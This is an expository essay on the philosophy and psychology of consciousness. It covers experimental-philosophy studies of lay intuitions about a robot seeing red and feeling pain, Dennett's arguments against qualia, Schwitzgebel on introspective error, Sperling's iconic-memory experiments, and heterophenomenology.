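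Seeing red and feeling pain are philosophers' favourite examples of phenomenally conscious states. Anyone who groups them together as phenomenally conscious should attribute both or neither to Jimmy, a robot. Participants without philosophical training said that he saw red (average 5.15) but denied that he felt pain (2.54). Those with a philosophical background leaned towards denying that he saw red, though their average of 3.48 was only half a point below "not sure". A project that repeated 40 experimental philosophy studies, including this one, again found laypeople more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

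Chalmers and several others object that "see" has two readings. In the functional sense, Jimmy sees red if he can use light to tell red things from others, which he can. In the other sense, he sees red only if he has a visual experience. "Pain" much more readily suggests a feeling. Laypeople could therefore share the philosophers' concept and still give these answers, because they took the question about seeing functionally and the question about pain as being about a feeling.

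Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested this by letting people tick several descriptions of what the robot Jimmy did, including "detected green" and "saw green". Only 7 of 25 people ticked "saw" for Jimmy, against 16 of 28 for a human called Timmy. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma points out that only half the participants said that Timmy had detected green, although he had just picked out the green box, so the list was probably discouraging people from ticking descriptions. When Sytsma repeated the study with blue boxes and 90 participants, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half said that Jimmy did.

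These results restore the original finding but do not answer Chalmers's objection. Sytsma himself suspects that people treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in this setting, as the objection claims. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the work across cultures and addressed the objection more directly by asking whether Jimmy *experienced* red. People still tended to say that he did. Chalmers replies in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020) that even "experiencing red" is less likely than "feeling pain" to make people think of how the state feels.

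If every rewording met the same reply, it would be hard to know what could count against that reply. But it has some independent support. Reuter reports that when researchers ask about dreaming or vivid imagining, people group these with pain and other feelings. Someone dreaming of a red box has no actual box to detect, so laypeople may recognise the felt side of vision when no external object distracts them from it. The robot studies cannot show this because the robot always has a box in front of it.

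Sytsma's own explanation is that ordinary people think of colours as being in objects and pains as being in parts of the body, whether or not anyone is aware of them. Most philosophers find this unlikely for pain, because they hold that unfelt pains cannot exist. Yet when Reuter and Sytsma described a soldier who shows no sign of pain until the battle is over, 70.2% of participants said that he had a pain during the battle but did not feel it. In another study, 65% thought it possible that a woman whose ankle seemed to hurt was only hallucinating a pain. Later researchers found that such answers depend heavily on context, and some think the word "pain" has more than one ordinary meaning. Either way, philosophers cannot assume that people will understand a question about pain to be about a feeling.

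### Is pain just brain activity?

Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, asked about the problem intuitions themselves rather than about robots. He recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They read that neuroscientists had found activity in the brain's dorsal posterior insula whenever someone felt pain, and that the location of the activity within this region determined whether the pain throbbed or stabbed. They also read a parallel story about water and H2O, since philosophers have often said that H2O explains water in a way that brain activity could never explain pain. Participants then rated two claims about each case from 1 to 6. The table counts any rating above 3 as agreement.

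| What people read about pain | Participants | Agreed that brain activity fully explains it | Agreed that it is just brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain findings | 58 | 81% | 79% |
| All, some or none of the findings | 64 | 81% | 77% |
| The findings, and that the relation remains controversial | 60 | 47% | 57% |

In the first study, people agreed about pain almost as readily as about water. In the second, they agreed somewhat more readily about water. This may reflect the contrast that philosophers describe, but it is far weaker than the philosophers' own conviction. In the third, Díaz told participants that pain is subjective and brain activity objective, and that people had debated the relation for centuries. Agreement fell to about half. The new wording may have drawn out an intuition that the first version had hidden, or people may have moved towards the middle out of politeness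 after learning that experts disagree.

Díaz looked at the reasons participants gave for denying that pain is just brain activity. Fifteen said something like "pain is more than neural activity", and fifteen said that brain science is still too primitive, with four people counted in both groups. The coders often disagreed about how to classify answers, so Díaz put little weight on these counts. A fourth study, with 119 people, measured the possible causes directly. Those who thought the science in the story was good, or fairly complete, were less likely to report problem intuitions. Neither scores on a test of reflective thinking nor a measure of how much people attend to their feelings made a significant difference. Díaz concluded that people think good science is hard to do, and that this suggests there is no hard problem.

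That conclusion goes well beyond the results. Someone who already thinks that an account of brain activity leaves out the feeling of pain will naturally judge the science incomplete, so the intuitions could be influencing the ratings of the science. Díaz saw this difficulty and checked whether attention to one's feelings explained the link between the ratings and the intuitions, and found that it did not. But the measure of attention consisted of statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", and a person can disagree with that and still know as well as anyone what a toothache feels like.

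The averages from the fourth study are also hard to interpret. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, participants' average agreement was 4.24 with the claim that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 4.33 with the claim that it cannot explain what it is like to feel pain, so on average they leaned slightly towards both. They may have taken "the properties of pain" and "what it is like" to mean different things, or they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read. The first possibility should interest Chalmers, because it would mean that some people accept the scientific explanation and still think it leaves out how pain feels.

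### What would count as having the concept

Wyrwa thinks this research has been measuring the wrong thing. Seeing red and feeling pain are both phenomenally conscious, according to philosophers, but they are also both automatic, carry information about the body or its surroundings, and help an animal survive. People may therefore group them together for reasons other than how the states feel, or separate them because of some other difference. Wyrwa proposes testing the full range of states that philosophers call conscious, including emotions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self, alongside mental states that philosophers think don't feel like anything. None of the sixteen papers Wyrwa surveyed had done this.

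Such a study would help, but the standard is demanding. Philosophers themselves disagree about whether thoughts have any distinctive feel, so there is no agreed list for laypeople to match. It is also strange to need so much apparatus to detect an idea that everyone is supposed to find obvious. Wyrwa replies that colour and pain are obvious examples only to people who have learned to use them as examples. That is fair, and it also counts against philosophers who introduce phenomenal consciousness by pointing to red and pain and expecting the reader to understand. Wyrwa accepts that the doubts count against both sides and treats the question as open.

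Chalmers suggests that even if most people have no single concept covering all experiences, from itches to the sight of a sunset, they could still have a concept of how pain feels and another of how red looks, and find each of these hard to explain physically. A person who wonders how brain tissue could hurt has a problem intuition, even if they have never wondered about colour. This suggestion defends the claim that the puzzle is widespread, but not the claim that phenomenal consciousness in general is obvious to everyone.

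According to Reuter's review, few of the early claims hold up in their original form. Gray and colleagues had found two groups of mental states, but later studies with more careful designs found three: bodily feelings, social emotions such as embarrassment and pride, and perception together with thought. Reuter finds some consensus, though not full agreement, that what a thing is made of affects whether people think it can feel. Reuter considers it unsettled whether laypeople share the dualist intuitions behind Mary and zombies, and people's answers vary enormously for reasons nobody has identified.

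### How universal is the puzzle?

People without philosophical training share some of these intuitions more than others. Most people in Gregory and colleagues' survey accepted the usual verdict about Mary, while most people in Fischer and Sytsma's experiment would not say that a physical duplicate lacked experience. The results of other duplication studies fall in between. Michael Forstmann and Pascal Burgmer asked adults about a perfect copy of a hamster, and they rated its mental life 1.15 points lower than the original's on a seven-point scale. On average, people still thought the copy had the mental states in question, but some of these were pieces of knowledge, which need not feel like anything. When Sytsma and Melissa Snater asked people about an exact duplicate of themselves, the average rating for "would feel pain" was 4.25 out of 7, close to the midpoint of the scale.

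There is little evidence from outside the English-speaking world. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian also found Knobe and Prinz's pattern in Hong Kong, but people there distinguished less sharply between companies and individuals. A comparison of Americans and South Koreans found no major differences in how they think about pain. Researchers disagree on whether one of the standard arguments about pain can be expressed in Mandarin.

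Chalmers's claim in 2020 was fairly modest. According to Díaz, he said that a good majority of people tend to report problem intuitions, at least among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures. Díaz's test of reflection does not support this claim, but it does little to refute it. The test consists of four trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. Someone may answer these well without ever having thought about what pain is.

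Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, asks what follows if some people really do lack problem intuitions. Many explanations attribute the intuitions to the basic workings of perception or introspection, which everyone presumably shares. The more basic the mechanism, the harder it is to explain why some people lack the intuitions. Phenomenal realists have a similar problem, because if consciousness itself makes people find it puzzling, they must explain why some conscious people are not puzzled. Irvine thinks it more plausible that the intuitions depend on things that vary, such as styles of thinking or academic commitments, and thinks illusionists can accept this more comfortably than realists can.

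A realist could answer that consciousness is only part of the cause of the intuition, and that people also have to compare their experience with what they know about brains. Irvine allows for a middle position like this. It fits the evidence reasonably well, but it makes the intuition partly a product of reflection and background knowledge, so the quality of that reflection matters a great deal.

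### Trained judgement

A philosopher may object that untrained opinion is not relevant evidence, just as nobody settles a question in physics by polling people who have not studied it. Brian Talbot made a related objection to Sytsma and Machery, arguing that they had collected quick reactions when only considered judgements matter. Sytsma and Machery replied with three more studies of the robot. In the first, people's scores on a test of reflective thinking did not correlate with their answers. In the second, participants took that test beforehand to make them think more carefully. In the third, they read the story in print so hard to read that they had to concentrate. In each study, most of the relevant participants still said that the robot saw blue. Thellman et al. (2026) likewise found, in a pilot study of 66 people, that views about robot minds mostly did not change after reflection.

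Training in philosophy involves more than a few minutes of concentration. Philosophers learn to keep to the terms of a story, to separate what is conceivable from what is possible, and to notice when a word like "see" has changed its meaning. Laypeople seem to have trouble with all three, which is a good reason to prefer trained judgement about what a thought experiment implies. It is much less clear that training gives anyone better access to experience. Sękowski and Rorot (2021), in *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, point out that if intuitions are just beliefs, those about consciousness are no better justified than any others. If they have special authority because people know their own minds directly, laypeople have that authority as much as philosophers do.

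A physics student who misjudges how a pendulum will swing can watch it and correct the mistake, but a student who judges that zombies are conceivable can compare that judgement only with those of teachers and classmates, who may share it. Philosophy courses could therefore teach people to have the intuition. They could also select for it, since someone who sees no puzzle about consciousness is unlikely to spend a career on it. The philosophers in Sytsma and Machery's study may have been reluctant to say that the robot saw red because they understood experience better, or because they had often read "seeing red" as an example of something robots lack. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same students before and after their first course in the philosophy of mind, including those who dropped out.

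## How far people can be wrong about their own experience

People may feel sure of what a toothache is like or how coffee tastes. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, used fifteen intuition pumps to undermine part of that confidence. The title comes from his joke dictionary of philosophers' names, in which to "quine" something real is to deny firmly that it exists. He argued against qualia in the narrow sense of ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known properties of experience. He accepted that people have conscious experiences and that these experiences have properties, but denied that any of the properties are special in these ways.

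### The coffee tasters

Chase and Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House to keep the flavour the same year after year. After six years, neither likes it any more. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as when he arrived, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or some other part of his perceptual machinery, so the coffee no longer tastes that way to him.

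Either man could be wrong. The taste might have changed too slowly for Chase to notice while his standards stayed the same, which would put him in the condition Sanborn describes. Sanborn might be misremembering the old flavour. Or both taste and standards might have changed a little for each man. Each knows that he used to like the coffee and now doesn't. To find out why, he would have to compare today's taste with the taste six years ago, but he has only his memory of it, and concentrating harder on the coffee in his mouth will not tell him whether that memory is accurate.

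Other people could test the two stories. If Chase cannot recognise the same coffee in blind tastings a few minutes apart, it is hard to believe he has remembered a taste for six years. A fault in the nerves from Sanborn's tongue would support his version. But a tasting test measures the combined effect of how the coffee tastes to a man and how he responds to that taste, so it cannot distinguish a small change in one from a small change in the other.

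Dennett then supposes that surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty. Chase gradually adapts, calls sugar sweet again and stops wanting gravy on his ice cream. Physiologists find that the adaptation took place in the process that compares new tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to Chase, and his memory of sweetness has changed to match. Or perhaps the comparison happens before he experiences the taste, and the adaptation has brought the old sweetness back. Chase cannot tell which is true. Dennett argues that the physiologists can't either, because their theory doesn't specify where in the process the experience occurs. They can't settle the question by asking Chase, because his opinion is what they were trying to check.

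### The plug that fits both ways

In 1690 John Locke raised the possibility that two people might see different colours in the same thing. They could not find out by talking, because both learned the word "blue" from the same blue objects. Dennett imagines a machine, borrowed from the film *Brainstorm*, that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. The receiver closes his eyes and accurately describes everything the sender is looking at, except that he reports a yellow sky and red grass. This seems to prove that the two people see colours differently, but when a technician turns the machine's plug over and reinserts it, the receiver reports a blue sky and green grass.

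Nothing about the machine shows which way up the plug should go. Its builders could only adjust it until the two people's reports agreed, and they already knew that people's reports can agree even if their experiences differ.

Several philosophers tried to avoid this problem by putting both experiences in one head. In their example, someone wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow, while nobody else notices any change. They argued that this person can surely tell that their colour experience has inverted. Dennett replies that surgeons could have produced the same shock in two ways. They could have crossed the signals in the optic nerve, which would invert the experience. Or they could have left vision alone and crossed its links to memory, so that grass looks the way it always did but no longer matches what the person remembers. Memory connects today's colours with yesterday's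 as the cable connects the two people, and a surgeon could have inverted that connection too.

### From "cannot tell" to "no fact"

In each of these stories, the person cannot tell by introspection what has changed. This refutes the view that people know directly whether their qualia have stayed the same. Dennett wanted the stronger conclusion that there are no qualia, and therefore no facts about them that Chase is missing.

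The stronger conclusion needs another premise, that a claim is empty if nobody could ever check it. Dennett described the lesson of the colour stories as a stronger form of the "verificationist" argument against qualia, which relies on this premise. But an oak had some number of leaves on a particular summer's day a thousand years ago, even though nobody will ever know how many. A phenomenal realist can reject the premise and say that the taste either changed or did not, though Chase will never find out which.

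Dennett also had an argument that depends less on what people can check. In it, Chase's wife thinks his dislike of the coffee is part of how it tastes, and tells him that "once you add the dislike you change the experience". Beer drinkers imply the same when they say that nobody could like the taste of the first sip. If they are right, a taste depends partly on how the person reacts to it, so it is not intrinsic. If the taste is separate from all of Chase's reactions, his recognising it is another reaction, which could be mistaken, and he does not know the taste directly. Either way, a taste cannot have all the features that qualia are supposed to have.

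Dennett thought most people had never chosen between these two ideas of taste. He imagined a pill that would leave the taste of cauliflower exactly as it was but make him like it. He suspected this description was contradictory. He also thought that after taking the pill, he could not tell from his experience whether the taste had changed or only his attitude to it. There are similar puzzles about real patients. One man could not name the colours he saw, yet he matched and sorted them without error and was unaware that anything was wrong. When Dennett asked philosophers how to describe such cases in terms of qualia, some had strong but conflicting opinions, and others did not know what to say.

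Dennett used the example of people who wear glasses that turn the image they see upside down to argue that a question about experience may have no right answer. After several days, the wearers adapt very well. Either their visual field has turned the right way up again, or the rest of the mind has turned over to match it. Dennett thought there was no answer as to which had happened, because there is no fact about which way up a visual field is apart from how the person reacts to it. He wanted to treat tastes and colours the same way.

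A realist can accept much of this and give up only part of the traditional definition. Perhaps Chase knows how the coffee tastes while he is drinking it but is a poor judge of whether it tasted the same six years ago. Dennett expected someone to insist "I know how it is with me right now", and asked what the point of saying this was if nothing followed about Chase and Sanborn. It would still follow that the coffee tastes some way to the person drinking it. The comparison with the glasses also holds only if there is no more to a taste than a person's reactions to it. People who think that Mary's robot counterpart could work out what red is like will probably accept this, and others will not.

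Dennett is more persuasive when he argues that an experience can seem simpler than it is. Someone who plucks the lowest string of a guitar may hear a single, indescribable guitar sound. If they touch the string lightly above the octave fret and pluck it again, they hear a high, pure note. When they then pluck the open string again, they can hear the high note within the low one. It was there the first time too, as one of the overtones that make a guitar sound different from a lute. Dennett concluded that experiences seem indescribable because they respond to very complicated properties that nobody has yet learned to analyze. The example does not prove that seeing red has hidden parts, but it does show that an experience can seem to have no parts and still have them. So the apparent simplicity of seeing red is not enough to show that no description could ever have told Mary about it.

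### Schwitzgebel on present experience

Chase's problem is with his memory. Schwitzgebel (2008) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people also make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they are calm and attentive and take their time.

Schwitzgebel's first examples come from emotion. He asks whether joy always feels much the same, whether it is in the head or the chest, and whether anger is just the feeling of a body getting worked up. Few people can answer these questions as easily as they can say how many wheels a car has. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again, he looks for the anger and sincerely finds none, but he is usually wrong. One could object that he is angry without feeling it, so there was no feeling for him to miss. Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains every case, but he has no separate evidence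 that the anger was felt.

His case is stronger for vision. Most people he asks say that a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot of desk, looks sharp and clear at any one moment. Yet the eye picks up fine detail only within a degree or two of where it is pointed, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Dennett had suggested checking this with a playing card, drawn without looking at it. The reader stares straight ahead and slowly brings the card in from the side at arm's length. Most people are astonished at how close to the centre the card has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen.

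Schwitzgebel points out that the card tests what people can detect, and they might experience more than they can detect if the brain fills in the rest from what it knows. So he also asks people to let their eyes wander over the cover of a book while they attend to the parts they are not looking at. Most of them decide, to their surprise, that only a small, shifting patch is clear. He suspects that they went wrong at first because they looked at each object in turn to check whether it was clear, and concluded that everything was clear at once.

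The third example is thought. In 2002, professional philosophers of mind at a summer seminar in Santa Cruz spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the mental images, silent words and emotions that often come with it. At the end, 17 said it does and 8 said it does not.

Schwitzgebel's argument holds whichever side is right, because the other side is then wrong about its own experience. If thinking has its own feel, eight philosophers looked for something that is present whenever they think and did not find it, and if it doesn't, seventeen reported a kind of experience that does not exist. The same goes for vision. If the whole desk does look clear at once, the people who changed their minds are the ones in error.

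This reasoning fails if people's experiences differ as much as their reports do. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe because people's bodies and behaviour are so alike. He would take it more seriously if people who report a wide area of clear vision also did much better on eyesight tests. Another possibility is that people's experiences are alike until introspection changes them in different ways. But introspection would then reveal little about ordinary, unexamined experience.

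Disagreement also shows that someone is wrong only if people mean the same thing by their words. Schwitzgebel thinks that some of the disagreement in Santa Cruz was verbal. Of the eight who said no, some denied that thinking feels like anything and others said that its feel is all imagery. He suspects that these two groups differed only over whether having an image counts as thinking. He doesn't think the main split was verbal, because he finds the question hard to answer himself. The philosophers' theories may still have influenced their reports, though he would count that as another way for introspection to go wrong. People asked about the desk are less likely to be disagreeing about a word. But they corrected their first answer by introspecting more carefully, so that example counts more against untrained introspection than against introspection in general. In 2008 Schwitzgebel saw no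 strong evidence that training could protect people from most such mistakes.

He accepts that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain, or about the colour of a bright red object straight ahead. But he objects to treating these cases as typical, and notes that it is just as hard to be wrong about the chair one is sitting on. He suspects that people are so confident about the rest of their experience because nobody corrects them. A person who misjudges the width of a doorway bumps into the frame, but nothing comparable happens to someone who misjudges how much of the desk appears in sharp focus.

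### Missed changes and Sperling's letters

Psychologists have found that people can miss large things in front of their eyes. In change blindness experiments like those Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark reported in 1997, a picture alternates with an altered copy, with a brief blank screen in between. Viewers often take a long time to find the change, although it is obvious once pointed out. In a related experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, many people counting passes in a ball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it.

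A missed change shows that people are wrong about what they would notice, but not necessarily about what they experience. One natural explanation is that people experience much less than they think they do. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, describe another that some theorists prefer, in which a viewer might have experienced the whole of both pictures but failed to remember the first one or to compare it with the second. On this view, people experienced the gorilla too, but forgot it.

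In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) had already found a way to separate what people take in from what they can remember long enough to report. His five participants saw each card for a twentieth of a second. The hardest cards had twelve letters and numbers in three rows of four. When participants tried to write down everything, they got an average of 4.3 symbols right, although people in such experiments insist that they saw more. Showing six-letter cards for anywhere from 15 to 500 milliseconds made no consistent difference to how many letters they got right.

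Sperling then asked participants to write down only one row, which he indicated with a high, medium or low tone. They did not know in advance which row it would be. He used the row as a sample, just as an examiner tests part of a course to estimate how much a student knows of the whole. Since participants could report about three of the four symbols in whichever row he chose, he inferred that they must have had about nine of the twelve available.

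| When the tone sounded | Correct symbols in the requested row | Estimated symbols available, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds before the card appeared | 82% | 9.8 |
| As the card disappeared | 76% | 9.1 |
| One second after it disappeared | 38% | 4.6 |

For a moment after the card disappeared, people had access to about twice as much information as they could report. A second later, they had lost nearly all of the extra.

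Ned Block argues that participants in Sperling's experiments experienced even the letters they could not name. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, memory and report. According to *Does spatial attention modulate sensory memory?*, most of the empirical support for his view that phenomenal consciousness holds more than people can access comes from these experiments. If Block is right, people who say they saw all the letters are correct, and they cannot name them all because the experience fades before they finish. His view also challenges theories on which a state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. Brown (2014) defends these theories against Block in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*.

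Sperling measured how much information was available, which does not settle how much people experienced. The tone may have picked out a row that people were already experiencing in full. Or the visual system may have held most of the letters without people experiencing them, and the tone brought one row into experience before the rest decayed. People's reports that they saw all the letters fit both explanations, because they could mean that people saw each letter's shape or only that they saw letters all over the card.

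Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, tested whether people judge their own accuracy as well when they rely on the brief surplus as when they rely on working memory. The 101 people in their analysis saw a ring of coloured letters for a quarter of a second. Either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after it disappeared, they reported where a particular letter had been and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program added a letter to the ring after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake, so that everyone was right about half the time at both delays.

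People could handle more letters after the short delay (d = 0.32), as expected from Sperling's results. But after the long delay, their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy (d = 0.47). Comay and colleagues assume that people judge their own accuracy better when they are more conscious of the information they are using, so they take this as evidence against the view that experience is rich. An earlier study found no such difference, but its participants knew in advance which position to attend to.

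Block could question the assumption. A confidence rating is a kind of report, so it measures how much of the information people can access, and he claims that people experience more than they can access. After the short delay, participants were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so they still had some sense of how accurate they were. The result makes the rich view less attractive to someone who already thinks that people experience only what they can access. But it is hard to see how any experiment that relies on reports could refute someone who thinks that experience can occur without access.

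### Partial awareness

Many of these experiments let people report only that they saw something or that they did not. Kim and Chong argue that awareness comes in degrees and can be partial. For example, someone might be aware of a thing's colour but not its shape. If they are right, a person with a faint or partial experience has no accurate answer to give, and researchers may blame introspection for an error caused by their own question.

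Kim and Chong's main example is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When researchers make them guess, they can still tell which way a line is tilted or a shape is moving much more often than chance. Many theorists treat this as vision without experience. Kim and Chong favour the view that these patients have a weak, degraded experience and are cautious about calling it seeing. When patients can choose among four answers (no experience, a weak experience, an almost clear experience or a clear experience), the gap between what they report and what they can do seems to disappear. Several supposed cases of unconscious perception in healthy people have also failed to replicate when researchers used finer scales.

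The four-point scale may not always be more accurate. A patient who has only a hunch that something moved might choose "weak experience" because it is the closest option. If so, the scale itself would create the match between report and performance.

Kim and Chong use the same idea to explain why experience seems richer than what people can report. They cite Florian Cova and colleagues, who repeated Sperling's experiment and a similar later one but let participants describe partial experiences. Participants then said they had seen the display in a partial and generic way, which fits what they could report much better than Block's account does. In one of Kim and Chong's own studies, people doing a visual task could tell that their vision gets worse away from the centre, so the belief in a wide field of clarity may be less firm than Schwitzgebel's informal interviews suggest. They also cite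 evidence that people can do more than researchers had assumed, since some who said they had missed an unexpected object could still pick out its location, colour and shape.

Kim and Chong accept that some errors remain. They think blindsight and unconscious perception may be real, but that researchers have probably overestimated how common they are. In their own experiments, people who saw several faces at once did not notice when the fine detail was missing, and people were unaware that their vision falls off faster above and below the centre than to the sides. Kim and Chong limit their argument mainly to vision, and to the aspects of consciousness that affect what people can do or say. They accept that they cannot test claims about experience that has no such effects, so they cannot rule out the strongest form of Block's view. The intuitions they defend are everyday expectations, such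 as what a person who sees a cup will be able to do with it, and have little to do with judgements about Mary or zombies.

A finer scale also cannot help with some of Schwitzgebel's examples. Nobody forced his interviewees to choose between "seen" and "not seen" when they said the whole desk looked clear. The philosophers in Santa Cruz disagreed about whether a kind of experience exists, not about how much of it they had.

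### Details and existence

Nearly all these mistakes are about what an experience is like. Someone who thinks a square foot of desk looks clear, when only a small patch does, still has a visual experience but misjudges it. Schwitzgebel can call this a mistake only because he thinks there is an experience to misjudge. Closer to Truth describes him as a robust realist about experience who strongly doubts how well people know its structure. His examples therefore do not by themselves support the view that there are no experiences. Dennett's coffee tasters do not support it either, since he used them to argue against qualia while granting that conscious experience is real.

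But some mistakes are about more than details. If the eight philosophers in Santa Cruz were right, seventeen people sincerely reported a kind of experience that nobody has. Schwitzgebel also suggests that a dreamer might judge that they are experiencing red when they are having no colour experience at all. If people can be wrong about whether a whole kind of experience exists, someone might ask why they could not be wrong about all kinds at once.

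People who are wrong about one of their experiences may be wrong about others, but such mistakes are a poor reason to doubt that people have experiences at all. The disputed cases are also the hard ones, such as the feel of a thought or a colour in a dream, and Schwitzgebel himself sets vivid pain apart from them. He allows that "I am conscious" may be a judgement nobody can get wrong, because it may be impossible to make it without being conscious, though he thinks that anyone satisfied with this expects very little of introspection. Philosophers who hold that no one has ever felt pain therefore need an argument that applies to the easiest introspective judgements as well as the hard ones.

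## Treating reports of experience as data

Researchers who study consciousness have to rely on people's reports of their experience, even though these reports are sometimes wrong. Early psychologists tried to solve this problem by training their subjects to observe themselves. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Velmans describes how laboratories in the tradition of Wilhelm Wundt tried to list the simplest elements of experience. Oswald Külpe's laboratory found fewer than 12,000 distinct sensations, and Edward Titchener's found more than 44,435. The difference seems to have come largely from how each laboratory trained its subjects, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Behaviourists such as John Watson then argued that psychologists should stop discussing consciousness and study only behaviour.

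Dennett wanted to use people's reports of their experience as data without having to decide whether to believe them. He called this method heterophenomenology, meaning the description of another person's experience rather than one's own.

### From sounds to beliefs

Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, presents the method as something that nearly all psychologists already do:

1. The researcher records what a person says, along with any button presses that stand in for words.
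2. The researcher interprets these as speech acts, such as assertions, questions and corrections.
3. From the speech acts, the researcher compiles a catalogue of what the person believes about their own experience.
4. The researcher withholds judgement on whether those beliefs are true, and looks for what explains them in the person's brain and surroundings.

Dennett compares the third step to reading a novel, where a reader can work out what happens in the story without asking whether any of it is true. The person giving the report has complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is going on inside them. If they say part of their experience cannot be described, the researcher adds that belief to the catalogue too.

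Dennett admits that this is an odd way to treat someone. He imagines a subject bursting into his laboratory to warn him that the building is on fire. He writes down that the subject believes the building is on fire, and when the subject insists, he asks what it is like to think so. He takes the subject seriously as a source of information about the subject's beliefs, but not about fires. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who doubts the warning can look for smoke. Nobody else can observe the subject's toothache, so a researcher who withholds judgement about it needs some other way to reach a judgement eventually.

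The step from words to beliefs is also not entirely neutral. Gualtiero Piccinini objects in *A Note on Heterophenomenology* that Dennett gives no method for telling when people are lying or joking. He also thinks scientists may infer states other than beliefs. When his daughter says she is not hungry, he sometimes concludes that she isn't hungry and sometimes that she doesn't like the food, but seldom that she believes she isn't hungry. Dennett replies that the interpretation assumes very little, because he uses "belief" as engineers use "horsepower", to measure the state of a complicated system without implying anything about what is inside it. This makes the catalogue of beliefs easier to compile. But if beliefs in this sense only summarize what a person is disposed to say and do, the catalogue may leave out much of what goes on in the person's mind.

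### Levine's objection

The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that a theory of consciousness must answer to "conscious experiences themselves", and not merely to people's verbal judgements about them. Dennett responded by setting out four levels:

- (a) conscious experiences themselves
- (b) beliefs about these experiences
- (c) verbal judgements that express those beliefs
- (d) utterances

Researchers start with what people say about their experiences and use it to work out what they believe about them. Dennett treats those beliefs as the data to be explained, whereas Levine wants to include the experiences themselves. Dennett argued that including them would gain nothing. If people have experiences that they don't believe they have, those experiences are as hidden from them as from everyone else, so they can't add the experiences to the data. If people believe they have experiences that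 they don't have, researchers need to explain the beliefs, because there are no experiences to explain.

The claim about unbelieved experiences is right about what people can report, but other people may sometimes have better evidence of an experience than the person having it. If Schwitzgebel feels angry about the dishes when he sincerely denies it, his wife can tell that he is angry even though he cannot. Reports might also be less detailed than the experiences they describe. *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* (2026) considers the possibility that the brain systems responsible for report represent colour more coarsely than experience does, though it suggests that this is probably not much of a problem for ordinary judgements in normal viewing conditions. If researchers found good evidence of these more finely shaded experiences,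 a theory would have to account for them even though the people having them did not believe they were. Dennett's argument is therefore a good reason to begin with beliefs, but it does not settle what a finished theory has to explain, which is what Levine was talking about.

Dennett is also right that a belief in an experience that never occurred would still need explaining. But in both of his cases, what people believe about their experience differs from the experience itself. When someone correctly believes they have a toothache, the catalogue of beliefs misses nothing, yet explaining the belief may still not explain the pain. Chalmers makes this point in reply to Dennett, arguing that even if people never made mistakes about their experience, explaining their reports would not explain what they were reporting.

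A physicalist can answer that if the toothache causes the belief, researchers who trace the belief's causes will find the toothache among them. Chalmers would say that they will find only the nerve and brain activity that accompanies the toothache. This disagreement is the hard problem again, and Dennett's argument about mismatches does not address it.

### Mental rotation

Dennett used Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's experiments on mental rotation, published in 1971, to show that researchers already practise neutrality. Participants looked at pairs of line drawings and pressed one button if the drawings showed the same object from different angles, and another if they showed different objects. Most people say they solve the problem by turning one of the figures in their "mind's eye" to see whether it fits the other.

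Shepard and Metzler varied the angle between the two views and found that the time people took to answer rose linearly with it. Practised subjects seemed to rotate their images at about 60 degrees per second, so a pair 120 degrees apart took about a second longer than a pair 60 degrees apart. This is what one would expect if people really do rotate an image, but Zenon Pylyshyn and others quickly proposed explanations of the timing that did not involve rotation, and psychologists were still arguing about it when Dennett wrote.

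Dennett argues that people always say they are rotating images, so Shepard would have had no reason to run the experiment if psychologists simply believed them. He adds that if Pylyshyn's most extreme view had turned out to be true, people would have been badly wrong about what they were doing, and psychologists would have had to explain why it seemed to people that they were turning an image.

The example shows that psychologists do not take people's word for how their minds work, but it is weaker evidence about whether they take people's word for what they experience. Someone could doubt that the brain contains anything like a turning picture and still accept that people have an experience as of a figure turning. Psychologists can also test a report while trusting it to some extent, just as a nurse who checks a thermometer may have trusted its earlier readings.

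### Goldman and the blindsight patients

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997) that cognitive scientists regularly rely on their subjects' introspective reports. This practice conflicts with the traditional view that scientific evidence must come from methods that different investigators can use and agree on. In a passage quoted in *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, Goldman makes the stronger claim that scientists treat the private event itself as evidence.

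Goldman and Dennett argued by email about whether scientists trust people's reports of their own experience, and Dennett printed the exchange with *The Fantasy of First-Person Science* (2001). Goldman agreed that nobody trusts introspection about the unconscious processes behind thought, so mental rotation did not trouble him. But he thought scientists do trust people about many other things. His best example was blindsight, because researchers know only from the patients' reports that they see nothing in their blind area.

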